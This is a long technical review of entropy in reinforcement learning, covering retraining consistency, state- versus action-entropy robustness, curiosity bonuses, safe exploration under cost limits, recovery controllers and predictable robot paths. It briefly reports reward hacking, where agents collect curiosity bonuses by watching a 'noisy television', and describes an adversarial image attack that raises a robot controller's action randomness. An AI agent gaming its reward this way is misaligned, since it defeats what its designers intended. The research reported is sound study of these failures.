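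High temperatures do make the results of retraining more predictable. Hussing and colleagues prove that if two critics differ by at most D on any action, the KL divergence between their exponential policies at temperature α is at most 2D/α. Separate training runs therefore produce more similar agents when each agent is more random. This is useful for safety testing, because a test of one trained robot is weak evidence about the next if retraining changes its behaviour.

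A fixed high temperature reduces reward, so the researchers designed a method that raises the temperature where the estimates of two critics in the same training run differ and lowers it as they converge. Across 18 simulated control tasks, the method reduced the divergence between separately trained policies about a hundredfold with little or no loss of reward. Strong settings lost some reward, particularly with the less stable of the two algorithms tested. The policies' typical actions also became more similar, so the lower divergence wasn't due only to added randomness.

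### Raising a controller's entropy as an attack

An attacker can raise the entropy of a trained controller by altering its input. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a learned model of how the world changes to control simulated robots from camera images. The attacker knows the agent's networks and alters each image slightly. The paper compared five aims for these alterations, one of which was to make the agent's choice of action as random as possible.

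The researchers tested four agents on 20 tasks each. Raising action entropy did the most damage in 28 of the 80 agent-task combinations, second to lowering the agent's estimate of how well it was doing, which did the most damage in 32. Pushing the agent's choices away from its normal ones in any direction did the most damage in only 12. The researchers suggest that small random errors in torque add up, so that a robot arm misses its contact or a balancing robot falls.

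SAC at a high temperature learns to stay where a random action does little harm. The agent in this attack has not had that training for the added randomness, and the attacker can raise the entropy just as the gripper is closing. Running the mode policy would remove the added randomness, though the altered image may also change which action is most likely.

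## Random actions compared with varied routes when an obstacle appears

An agent trained for action entropy learns to stay away from places where only a few actions are safe. That helps little if an obstacle later blocks the route it has learned. Ashlag and colleagues compared this training with training for state-visitation entropy, which rewards an agent for spreading its time over many states. They expected an agent trained for action entropy to jitter along a single best path, and one trained for state-visitation entropy to spread over several good paths.

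### Two agents at a fork

Let d(s) be the share of its time that an agent spends in state s, pooled over many runs with early steps counting for more, and let r(s) be its average reward there. Training for action entropy maximises

Σ d(s) [r(s) + α H(A|s)],

and training for state-visitation entropy maximises

Σ d(s) r(s) + α H(d).

An agent can earn the full action bonus on one route by choosing randomly at every step along it. The state bonus depends on the entire pattern of visits, so the agent has to go to different places to earn it.

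For example, a hall might have a left door and a right door, each leading to a corridor of nine rooms with an exit at the end. The agent has two actions, left and right. In the hall, its action determines which corridor it enters, but in a corridor, either action moves it to the next room. A jittery agent always enters the left corridor and then chooses its actions at random. A two-route agent tosses a coin to choose a corridor and makes no random choices after that. If a wall blocks the left corridor, the jittery agent never gets out, while the two-route agent gets out half the time.

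### What each adversary knows

Ashlag and colleagues prove that planning with each bonus is equivalent to planning against an adversary who alters the rewards. Eysenbach and Levine had already shown this for action entropy, and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to KL divergence and other penalties.

For state entropy, suppose the adversary lowers the average reward in state s by Δ(s). With S states and a budget ε, the adversary must respect

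α ln[(1/S) Σ exp(Δ(s)/α)] ≤ ε.

The adversary wants the agent's average loss, Σ d(s) Δ(s), to be as large as possible. Setting the derivatives to zero makes exp(Δ(s)/α) proportional to d(s), and spending the whole budget then gives

Δ(s) = ε + α ln(S d(s)).

The agent's average loss is therefore ε + α[ln S − H(d)]. Because ε and ln S are constants, a policy that maximises reward plus α times state entropy also maximises its worst-case reward.

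Eysenbach and Levine's adversary works the same way within each state, and with A actions the agent loses ε + α[ln A − H(A|s)], averaged over the states it visits. (The table of worst-case rewards by Ashlag and colleagues leaves out the constants α ln S and α ln A, but their formulas for the agent's guaranteed reward include them.)

The adversary in the action-entropy problem only needs to know how the agent chooses in its current state, and it takes the most reward from the action the agent prefers there. The adversary in the state-entropy problem knows where the agent spends its time across the whole environment, and it takes the most reward from the places the agent visits most. The table applies both adversaries to the agents at the fork, with α = 1, ε = 0, no discounting, and entropies in nats.

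| | Jittery agent | Two-route agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average action entropy | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| State-visitation entropy | 2.30 | 2.93 |
| Trajectory entropy | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reward per step lost to the adversary who knows its choices | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Reward per step lost to the adversary who knows its visits | 0.64 | 0.02 |

Each agent resists one adversary well and the other badly. The agent with more random actions follows a more orderly path, since anyone who knows its policy can predict every room it will enter.

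### A higher temperature covers more concentrated losses

Raising the temperature α enlarges the set of altered rewards that the guarantee covers. Suppose there are ten states, ε is 1, and the adversary lowers the reward in only one of them. The adversary can lower that reward by at most 1.2 points at a temperature of 0.1, 2.9 points at 1, and 7.2 points at 10. This maximum approaches 1 point as the temperature approaches zero, and 10 points as the temperature grows without limit, because the guarantee then limits only the average loss over all states.

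The wider coverage lowers the guaranteed reward by α[ln S − H(d)]. This reduction is zero for an agent that visits all states equally, but few useful tasks allow that. Brekelmans and colleagues measured regularisation as divergence from a reference policy and found that stronger regularisation increases robustness to altered rewards, although plots in Eysenbach and Levine's paper had seemed to show that it could reduce robustness.

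The size of the set can still exaggerate the protection, because many altered rewards don't change what the agent should do. If a designer gives the agent 5 points whenever it enters a room and takes them back when it leaves, the ranking of policies stays the same, apart from small corrections for discounting. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) prove that removing such duplicates leaves the best worst-case reward unchanged. When they trained agents for action entropy on rewards simplified this way, performance on the eight original tasks improved by 9% to 38%. Since the simplification doesn't change which policy is best, the gain presumably came from easier training.

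### A wall, scattered obstacles and a moved goal

Ashlag and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated tasks. In MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds, an agent had to cross an empty 8-by-8 grid from the top left to the bottom right. It could step forward or turn, and it earned a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. In Pusher, a robot arm had to push a puck to a goal.

The researchers compared agents trained with no bonus, with an action-entropy bonus, and with a state-entropy bonus. For each bonus, they used the largest weight that reduced normal performance by less than 5%, so that neither could gain robustness by doing much worse at the ordinary task. All three methods used the same underlying algorithm within each task. They repeated the training with 25 random seeds and tested each policy for 200 episodes in an environment that had changed since training.

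| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| Grid: a wall fills six squares of a randomly chosen column | State entropy clearly did best |
| Grid: seven single squares, chosen at random, become walls | Both bonuses helped, and action entropy did slightly better |
| Grid: the goal moves to a random square | Both bonuses helped, and state entropy helped more, especially when the goal moved far |
| Pusher: three small blocks stand between the puck and the goal | State entropy did substantially better |

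The paper plots success rates as curves with 96% confidence bounds but doesn't give the numbers, so which method did better is clearer than by how much.

Action entropy's small advantage with scattered obstacles makes sense, because a little randomness is enough for an agent to sidestep a single blocked square and continue along nearly the same route. To get past a long wall, the agent needs a different route.

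The agents trained for state entropy were also rewarded for some action entropy, because training was unstable without it. The comparison is therefore between action entropy alone and a mixture of the two. To separate their effects, the researchers took a policy trained with both bonuses and trained it for another two million steps with state entropy alone. Its action entropy fell sharply, but its reward and state entropy held steady, and it coped with the obstacle about as well as before. This is good evidence that the varied routes made the agent robust, although the action entropy may have been needed to find them.

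How the designers defined a state also mattered. The algorithm rewards the agent more for a visit the further it is from other recorded visits. In the grid, the researchers measured this distance using the agent's position and direction, but in Pusher they used only the puck's position. The agent therefore got no extra reward for moving the arm in new ways while the puck followed its usual path. Measuring distance over all the arm's joints might have made the arm's movements more varied but the puck's route less so.

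### Varied routes to the same result

These experiments count against a simple rule that a safe agent should keep outcomes orderly. Penalising trajectory entropy would have discouraged the variety that got the puck around the blocks, even though the puck was meant to end up at the same goal by any route. It seems better to penalise disorder in the final state, or in things the agent should not affect, and let the route vary where all the routes are safe.

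Choosing a route at random doesn't by itself raise the average success rate. If the wall is equally likely to block either corridor at the fork, both agents get out half the time. But the jittery agent always succeeds or always fails, depending on where the wall is, while the two-route agent gets out some of the time wherever the wall is. In Pusher, the researchers put the blocks on the best path, which favours an agent that sometimes takes another one. The wall in the grid was in a random column, so something else probably contributed there. An agent that has visited more squares has had more practice at reaching the goal from them, and may still find its way after the wall has stopped it.

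An agent can also use variety deliberately, by trying another route after one fails. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a set of policies in a single environment and gave them a bonus for visiting recognisably different states, but only when their task reward was close to the best achievable. The agent picks one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. In a changed environment, it tries each policy once and keeps the one that does best. This worked better than standard training when the researchers added obstacles, pushed on a joint or disabled some motors. The method requires that a few failures be tolerable, which is reasonable for a robot looking for a way through a building but not for one carrying a patient.

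Practice in more places also seems to matter on its own. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) scored runs in groups of four. They multiplied each group's average reward by the share of its runs that visited different sets of rooms. They then started the agents in rooms other than the usual one. The table compares this training with ordinary PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm.

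| Task and starting place | PPO | REINFORCE | Training for varied routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms, usual start | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Four Rooms, changed start | 15% | 83% | 89% |
| Go to an object, usual start | 46% | 73% | 80% |
| Go to an object, changed start | 21% | 41% | 61% |

PPO collapsed in Four Rooms, but REINFORCE largely avoided this without any reward for variety, so a lack of varied routes can't fully explain the collapse. Hamid and colleagues argue that action-entropy bonuses produce only local variation, but their comparison didn't include such a bonus as a separate method.

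### What the theorems leave uncovered

The proof about altered rewards doesn't apply to a wall, which changes where the agent's actions lead. For changes of this kind, Ashlag and colleagues prove only a lower limit on reward. If d′(s) is the agent's share of time in state s after the change, the limit covers changes that satisfy

α ln[(1/S) Σ (d(s)/d′(s))^(1/α)] ≤ ε.

When a wall blocks off a square that the agent used to visit, d′(s) becomes zero and the sum becomes infinite, so no budget is large enough. The limit also depends on the average logarithm of the reward, so it is zero in the grid, where most steps earn nothing. The success with walls is an experimental finding that this theorem doesn't explain.

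Adding action entropy at the same temperature covers the same set of changes but gives a weaker lower bound on the agent's reward. The researchers don't conclude that adding action entropy is harmful, since the agent's actual reward may be far above that bound.

They also prove that no entropy bonus can exactly represent robustness to changed dynamics. Suppose every state and action earns the same reward. Changing where actions lead then doesn't affect the total, so the worst case is the same as the normal case and the correct penalty is zero. But an entropy bonus depends on the policy and the original dynamics, not on the reward, so it would have to be zero for every other reward too. Any exact method must take account of how much reward the agent could lose. An entropy bonus can still lead to a robust policy in a particular task, as it did with the walls.

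Either kind of entropy can also make the worst runs worse. Performance in these runs is usually measured by conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen share of the worst runs. Ashlag and colleagues show that for any temperature, there is a task where the entropy bonus lowers this average by an arbitrarily large amount.

For example, an agent might choose between a sure route worth 10 points and a gamble that wins 121 points nine times in ten and loses 990 otherwise. The gamble is worth 9.9 points on average, so an agent that only maximises reward always takes the sure route. At a temperature of 1, an agent trained for action entropy gambles 47.5% of the time because the averages are close. It therefore loses 990 points in almost one run in twenty, and its worst 5% of runs average −940.

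State entropy does slightly worse here. If each run consists of the starting state and one final state, an agent trained for state entropy at the same temperature gambles 56% of the time. It prefers the gamble because winning and losing are different states, so the agent gets a bonus for the gamble's randomness. Its worst 5% of runs average −990. A designer who wants varied routes should therefore check that none of them are dangerous, because the bonus applies to safe and dangerous routes alike.

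### How few rollouts can produce a deterministic detour

During training, the algorithm estimates state entropy from a limited number of runs, or rollouts. If there are too few, the entropy bonus can produce a fixed detour instead of a variety of routes. Ashlag and colleagues illustrate this with a grid two squares high and six wide, where the agent starts at one end of the top row and must reach the other. The agent loses 0.05 points for each step and gains 1 point for each bit of state entropy. The pooled columns count every run equally.

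| Plan | Steps | Entropy within a run (bits) | Entropy pooled over many runs (bits) | Score from single runs | Score from pooled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight along the top row | 5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Toss a coin between the top row and a route along the bottom row | 6 on average | 2.79 | 3.51 | 2.49 | 3.21 |
| Wind up and down through every square | 11 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

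Of these plans, tossing a coin scores highest if the algorithm pools many runs. If it scores each run separately, taking a different route next time doesn't raise the score, and the winding route scores highest. That route is deterministic and passes through every square, so a single obstacle anywhere between start and goal will block it.

The mismatch also affects other objectives that depend on the whole distribution of visits. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) proves an upper limit on the loss from optimising for infinitely many runs when only a few will count. This limit shrinks as the square root of the number of runs grows. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that the mismatch can also occur when runs have no fixed end.

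A small number of runs also makes the entropy estimate less accurate. According to Ashlag and colleagues, the error falls with the number of runs n as n^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions in which the algorithm measures distance. Halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many runs, whereas halving the error in an estimate of average reward takes only four times as many. But the Pusher experiment used only the puck's two coordinates, so halving the error there would also take four times as many runs. The incentive to take a fixed detour therefore seems a more likely explanation for the result.

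In that experiment, the researchers divided each training batch of 32 runs into smaller groups and estimated the entropy separately within each group. They retuned the temperature for every group size. With only a few runs per group, state entropy could do worse than action entropy when the blocks were in place. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so a designer who tested the arm only without the blocks would have missed the problem.

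## Exploring widely while staying within safety limits

The agents that found their way around a wall had practised in many different places. An agent gets such practice by exploring, which means trying things whose value it doesn't yet know. A reinforcement learning agent must explore because it learns only from what happens to it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a single reward, in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained with that reward alone didn't find the goal in any trial, so they had nothing to learn from. With an added bonus for surprising events, they usually learned to reach the goal every time.

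Exploration also takes an agent into dangerous situations before it has learned to avoid them. How often that happens depends partly on the exploration method the designer chooses.

### Noise and surprise

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to add noise to its actions. This raises action entropy directly but may hardly change where the agent goes. Random steps along a corridor mostly cancel out, so an agent that starts at the closed end needs about 2,500 of them on average to get 50 rooms away. The same noise is dangerous at the edge of a roof, where one random step can cause a fall that later steps can't undo.

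Another way to encourage exploration is to reward the agent for surprise. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation x' from its present observation x and action a, and receives a bonus of −ln p(x'|x,a), where p is the probability the model assigned to x'. As the model improves, the bonus shrinks in familiar places, so the agent moves on to less familiar ones.

A bonus for surprising outcomes fails when the world itself is random. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the transition, which is the randomness left in the outcome once the state and action are known. This is the noise term in the one-step relation between action entropy and outcome entropy. An agent tossing a fair coin receives a bonus of 0.69 nats per toss, however often it has tossed the coin before. The agent therefore seeks the action with the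 most disordered outcome and may then take it every time, with no randomness in its choices.

In the standard example, the "noisy television", Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats this as reward hacking, in which an agent collects a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The bonus was supposed to measure how much the agent could learn, but the agent could collect it by watching random noise, which taught it nothing.

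According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the noisy TV problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for prediction errors in 1991. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward agents for reducing the error instead. Later researchers had the model predict only those features of the world that the agent can affect, but this fails when the agent can control the source of the noise, for example by using a remote to change a TV's channel.

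Random network distillation gives the agent a bonus when one network fails to reproduce the output of another, fixed network on the current observation, so it doesn't have to predict what happens next. The first network should fail only on unfamiliar observations, but every picture of white noise is unfamiliar. When *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested an agent that could watch such pictures anywhere in a maze, watching them earned the highest bonus.

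Random exploration can be hard to beat. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), agents explored a world with some random cells while training a model of it. Rewarding raw prediction error failed completely. Rewarding improvement in prediction left an average error of 2.94 after 35,000 steps, compared with 2.35 for an agent that acted uniformly at random, because chance fluctuations on the random cells can look like progress.

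An agent that earns a bonus for outcomes it can't predict may avoid accidents or cause them, depending on how surprising they are. Burda and colleagues' agents learned to avoid dying in video games without being penalised for it, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. To such an agent, death is "just another transition", to be avoided only if it is boring. A household robot with the same bonus might keep dropping trays of glasses because they break differently each time.

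### Covering the states without random actions

The third approach is to make coverage itself the objective. Hazan and colleagues have the agent maximise

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s),

where d(s) is again the agent's pooled share of time in state s. Their algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. It estimates d for the present collection.
2. It gives each state a reward of roughly −ln d(s), so rarely visited states pay most.
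3. It finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible on this reward.
4. It adds that policy to the collection with a small weight, scales down the others, and repeats.

Hazan and colleagues prove that this method comes within any chosen ε of the highest possible entropy. The number of rounds it is guaranteed to need grows roughly in proportion to the number of states and to 1/ε². The guarantee is therefore practical for a small grid but of little use for a robot with a camera, whose images can produce a vast number of states.

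A bonus for surprise fades as the agent learns, so nothing ensures that the final policy still explores. Maximizing state-visitation entropy instead produces a final policy that covers the states, but the agent can still get stuck watching a television that shows random channels. If the picture counts as part of the state, an agent that watches 1,024 random channels has a state-visitation entropy of 10 bits, while one that tours eight rooms has 3. The designer therefore has to decide which differences between states should count for exploration.

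With the collection, only the choice of policy for each run is random. Hazan and colleagues also show that a single memoryless policy can achieve the same average coverage by taking each action in each state as often as the collection does on average. This policy generally has to choose its actions at random.

This randomness makes up for missing memory. The earlier result from Mutti and colleagues was that a deterministic agent with memory can match any other agent's coverage within a single run. They also give a lower bound on how much an agent loses without memory. Suppose only one next action is best given where the agent has been, and the best memoryless policy takes it with probability p. That policy then falls short by at least 1 − p times the gap between the best achievable entropy and the next best. In the example with two rooms, the memoryless agent makes the right second choice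 half the time and the gap is 1 bit, so it loses half a bit.

In one of Mutti and colleagues' test worlds, which has three states in a row, an agent only has to remember its previous state to visit the states evenly. It goes left if it came from the right, and right if it came from the left. In another, where the last state is hard to reach, agents with and without memory reached it equally well, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the other states.

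An agent can cover a wide area without acting randomly, for example by following a fixed route. This helps safety because an engineer can check the route for hazards before the agent sets off. But the engineer needs a map to do this, and an agent often explores because nobody has one.

### Coverage with a limit on cost

An agent that covers all states evenly will cover the dangerous ones too. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, add a limit. Their agent receives no reward for any task, only a cost c of 1 at each unsafe step, and has to

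maximise H(ρ) subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d,

where ρ is the distribution of visits over a run of fixed length and d is the limit on the expected total cost. Early and late costs count equally. An electric car, for example, can't discount the charge it will use in the last mile.

The algorithm turns the limit into a price, the multiplier ω, which starts each round at its previous value:

1. The agent runs its current policy several times and records the states and the average cost C.
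2. It changes ω by a small multiple of C − d, but never lets it fall below zero.
3. It adjusts its policy in small steps to increase entropy minus ω times expected cost.

With a cost limit of 20 and a step size of 0.01, an average cost of 50 raises the penalty weight by 0.3, and an average cost of 10 lowers it by 0.1. The agent estimates entropy from the distances between recorded states, because in a continuous world it almost never visits exactly the same state twice.

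Suppose an agent can divide its time freely among eight rooms, one of which is dangerous. Without a limit, it spends 12.5% of its time in the dangerous room and has an entropy of 3 bits. Limiting that time to 1% lowers the entropy to 2.86 bits, and banning entry lowers it to 2.81, so safety reduces coverage only slightly here. But if the agent faces a penalty of w times the fraction of its time spent in the dangerous room, it spends exp(−w) times as long there as in any other room. No finite penalty reduces this to zero, because the first few visits to a new place add entropy so steeply. An agent that maximises coverage will therefore spend as much time in danger as any limit above zero allows.

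The limit also applies only on average. A limit of one unsafe step per run allows one such step in every run, or a hundred in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. An average limit is reasonable for managing scratches and battery charge, but not for preventing falls from a roof.

Yang and Spaan tested the method on five simulated tasks. In the simplest, an agent moves around a flat area with a hazard in the middle. In two others, a car on a hill must not go too far left, and a cart with a pole on it has to stay within a region. In the two hardest, a robot moves among hazards, with 36 numbers describing the state, and a car moves among fixed and moving hazards, with 56. Yang and Spaan plot curves of entropy and cost over ten training runs, and the table gives the outcome.

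| Method | What it maximises | Coverage | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | State entropy | Wide, including the unsafe areas | Broken |
| SAC-λ | Action entropy, within the limit | Poor in the hazard area and both robot tasks | Met |
| SAC-λ with a novelty bonus | The same, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states | Generally better, but still poor in those three tasks | Met |
| CEM | State entropy, within the limit | Wide within the safe areas | Met by the end of training |

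The agents trained for action entropy stayed safe partly because they explored only a small area. CEM was within the safety limits by the end of training, but not necessarily before then, because it raises the penalty for unsafe behavior only after a batch of runs has exceeded the limit.

Yang and Spaan then used the trained explorers as guides for student agents learning the two robot tasks. The student stayed close to the guide's behaviour when the student was being unsafe, and the guide could take over when the student started to do something dangerous. The CEM guide helped the student earn high rewards quickly and kept it safe. The overcautious SAC-λ guide kept the student completely safe, but the student did worse than one that learned from scratch. With the reckless MEPOL guide, the student learned quickly but was about as unsafe as without a guide. Yang and Spaan didn't let the MEPOL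 guide take over, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the safety came from good exploration rather than from takeovers.

### Teams that stop moving

Caution can also keep a team from learning to work together. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, studied simulated rovers that had to gather at a point of interest in groups of a certain size without colliding. Their method, E2C, combines a multiplier like Yang and Spaan's with a bonus for observations that are rare within the current run. In the rover task, the bonus for an observation is 1 divided by the number of times the rover has recorded it. The safety limit can apply to each rover or to the team as a whole.

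With six to ten rovers, E2C earned about as much reward as agents with no limit and had about half the collision cost. The conference version, *Safe entropic agents under team constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and Loftin, 2025), reports up to a 50% reduction in unsafe behaviour. Team limits worked better than individual ones as the number of rovers grew.

In the more informative comparison, the agents had the same limits and differed only in how they explored. With six rovers and a tight limit of 2 collisions, agents rewarded for action entropy did worst. They kept breaking the limit, so the multiplier grew without bound and the collision penalty outweighed the task reward. A run lasts up to 80 steps, so a rover whose random moves cause a collision once in 20 steps has four collisions in a full run, however well it has learned to steer. Agents with no entropy bonus collided slightly less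 often than E2C but earned much less reward. When Aydeniz and colleagues loosened the limit for a harder version, the agents collided about equally often, and E2C still earned the most.

In another set of tasks, where the team faced an opponent, agents without the coverage bonus learned early in training to stand still, so they avoided collisions but failed the tasks.

### A controller that catches the robot

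In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a fixed recovery controller steps in before a robot falls. The designer uses height and tilt to define a safe region of postures around standing upright. Inside this region, the learning policy acts with its usual randomness. When the robot leaves the region, the recovery controller takes over until the robot returns or falls. The region starts small and grows during training.

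The learner updates its policy only from steps when it was in control, because it would otherwise attribute the results of the recovery controller's actions to its own policy. It also imitates the recovery controller, but only when the recovery worked.

The experiments used three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot; Ant, which has four legs; and a model of the Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Fall counts during training are averages over ten runs. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a multiplier that enforces a limit on falls.

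| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with ordinary PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| Falls with the recovery controller | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Recoveries that failed | 0.2% | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| Falls while training the recovery controller | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |

A limit on falls was enough on HalfCheetah, but on Go1 the two methods with limits far exceeded them, and one averaged 0.96 falls per episode against a limit of 0.05. Penalizing a robot for falling is little help if it hasn't yet learned how to stay up. The method with the recovery controller also earned more reward than either method with limits on all three robots.

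Recovery makes mistakes reversible. After a successful catch, the robot is standing again whatever it tried, so its posture depends little on the randomness of its earlier actions, and the agent keeps what it learned. A designer can therefore combine high action entropy with orderly outcomes, as long as the catches succeed. If failures are independent, a robot that needs a hundred catches has a 19% chance of at least one fall at HalfCheetah's failure rate, and is almost certain to fall at Ant's.

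Noise makes this harder. The researchers retrained HalfCheetah with random noise added to every action:

| Standard deviation of added noise | Average falls | Standard deviation across runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 211 | 4,609 |
| 0.05 | 182 | 267 | 4,212 |
| 0.10 | 388 | 329 | 2,813 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 | 1,807 | 1,863 |

Falls more than doubled when noise rose from zero to 0.10, but the difference is only about 1.8 standard errors because each setting had ten runs and the results varied widely. The collapse at 0.20, where the noise is about as large as the recovery controller's actions, is more convincing. The noise also disturbed the recovery controller, so some of the extra falls may come from the controller preventing fewer falls rather than from wilder exploration.

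The size of the safe region seems to matter more than moderate noise. The noise test used a wider region than the main experiment, so recovery started later. With the narrower region and no added noise, HalfCheetah fell an average of 15 times in one batch of runs and 33 times in another, compared with 164 in the noise test.

### When the later agent is safer

A robot that falls less during training isn't necessarily safer afterwards, since it may have learned to rely on the recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues checked this by switching the controller off. Ant then fell 90 times on average, compared with 939 for the version trained with ordinary PPO. After training, Go1 still needed recovery in about 5% of its steps and earned less reward without it, so the researchers recommend leaving the controller on permanently.

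Ant's improvement came mostly from imitating successful recoveries. Without that imitation, training with the same controller produced about 35,000 falls, nearly as many as the 37,600 under ordinary PPO. Random actions brought the robot to the edge of its balance, but it became safer because it was shown how to recover from there. Exploration that only produces accidents teaches much less. The robot trained with ordinary PPO still earned almost no reward after all its falls.

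The comparison should also include the falls in the last row of the fall-count table, which happened while the recovery controller was being prepared. If all of them are assigned to a single training run, the reduction in falls on Ant shrinks from 43-fold to twofold. If 40 runs share the controller, the reduction is 29-fold. Exploration is easiest to justify when the accidents happen once, in simulation or on a padded rig, and many later robots benefit. It is hardest to justify when the first mistake is disastrous, as in Yang and Spaan's example of an agent that causes a blackout by exploring freely while running a power network.

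Much depends on how well the recovery controller prevents falls. When Daneshmand and colleagues tried poor recovery controllers on Walker2D, a two-legged robot, it fell about three times as often as with ordinary PPO and failed to learn its task. They recommend testing a recovery controller first, by starting it from postures in which the robot would otherwise fall and counting how often it prevents a fall. The controller's training score didn't predict how often it would succeed.

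## Robots that people can predict and patrols that intruders cannot

A recovery controller can keep a robot from falling, but people nearby still don't know where the robot is going. A nurse who misjudges which way a delivery robot will turn may step in front of it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore train robots to follow paths that are easy to predict. A security patrol needs to be hard to predict, because an intruder who can work out where the guards will be can go somewhere else.

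### A charge for unpredictable paths

Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or PARL, trains an agent to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] − k h,

where h is the entropy rate of the state path and k sets how much predictability matters. At k = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike an agent that earns reward for staying in familiar states, a PARL agent can tour many places without any charge, as long as it follows a set route.

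To learn from individual steps, the agent needs a charge for each one. The natural choice is local entropy, the uncertainty about the next state given the present one:

l(s) = −Σ P_π(s'|s) ln P_π(s'|s), with P_π(s'|s) = Σ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a).

The entropy rate is the long-run average of the local entropy l(s) along the agent's path, and l(s) depends on the policy π. At a junction between two quiet corridors, it is zero for a robot that always turns left, 0.47 bits for one that turns left nine times in ten, and 1 bit for one that tosses a fair coin. The penalty for turning left therefore depends on how often the robot turns left, whereas standard algorithms assume that an action in a given state always has the same reward.

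Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace local entropy with the world's noise after each action,

n(s,a) = −Σ P(s'|s,a) ln P(s'|s,a),

which doesn't depend on the policy. It leaves out any randomness in the agent's own choices, but they prove that an agent can still find the most predictable policy this way:

1. Average noise is never higher than local entropy, because not knowing the action can only add uncertainty about the next state.
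2. The two are equal if the policy is deterministic.
3. Since the noise charge is fixed for each state and action, some deterministic policy π* has the lowest long-run average noise.

If N(π) is the long-run average noise and h(π) the entropy rate, then for every policy π,

h(π*) = N(π*) ≤ N(π) ≤ h(π).

So no policy, random or not, has a lower entropy rate than π*. If reward is also averaged over the long run, the same argument shows that some deterministic policy maximizes reward minus k times the entropy rate. The proof assumes that the agent can always get back to every state, so it doesn't cover a robot that can fall down the stairs and be unable to climb back up.

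In a deterministic world the noise is zero for every policy, so PARL does not discourage a robot from choosing its turn at random at each junction. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent remains free to explore. But a designer who wants a predictable robot should therefore run the mode policy after training.

The agent also has to learn the noise, so it trains a network to predict the next state and treats large prediction errors as a sign of noise. If the learned transition probabilities are off by at most 5% in a world of 1,000 states, the entropy rate estimate can be wrong by about half a nat.

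The method also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which can make it overestimate uncertainty. If a pedestrian always steps left or right and each is equally likely, the model predicts the average, which is straight ahead, where the pedestrian never goes. The error is large even though there are only two possible outcomes, so the method penalizes the agent for far more than the 1 bit of real uncertainty.

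### Walking robots at different weights

Jarne Ornia and colleagues built PARL on top of PPO and trained ten agents at each weight on three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, the four-legged Ant, and HalfCheetah. They tested each agent in 50 runs, and the table gives the averages for the mode policy. They estimate the entropy rate as the average logarithm of the squared prediction error, so a fall of 1.39 means the typical error has halved.

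| Weight k | Walker: reward | Walker: entropy rate | Ant: reward | Ant: entropy rate | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PPO) | 3,145 | 0.74 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | −0.20 | 2,634 | −0.41 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
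| 0.5 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

A weight of 0.05 made all three robots more predictable with no clear loss of reward. Most of the rewards have standard deviations above 1,000, so the small gains in reward mean little. At 0.5, the walker and Ant lost about 60% of their reward. The abstract calls the policies near-optimal, which is fair for HalfCheetah and for small weights but not for the walker and Ant at 0.5.

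Ant probably became predictable by moving less. At a weight of 0.5, its runs lasted almost the full 1,000 steps, but its reward per step fell from about 3.7 to 1.2, and its recorded postures stayed within a tiny range.

The walker trained with ordinary PPO had an entropy rate of 1.19 when it sampled its actions and 0.74 when it ran the mode policy, so removing the random choices lowered the rate by 0.45. Training with a weight of 0.5 lowered it by another 2.7, so most of the improvement came from how the robot moved.

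### A slower car and a faster one

The driving experiments simulated a highway and a roundabout with other traffic. The agent earned reward for keeping to a desired speed and lost reward for collisions. The table also includes a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learns a value for each action and usually takes the one with the highest value.

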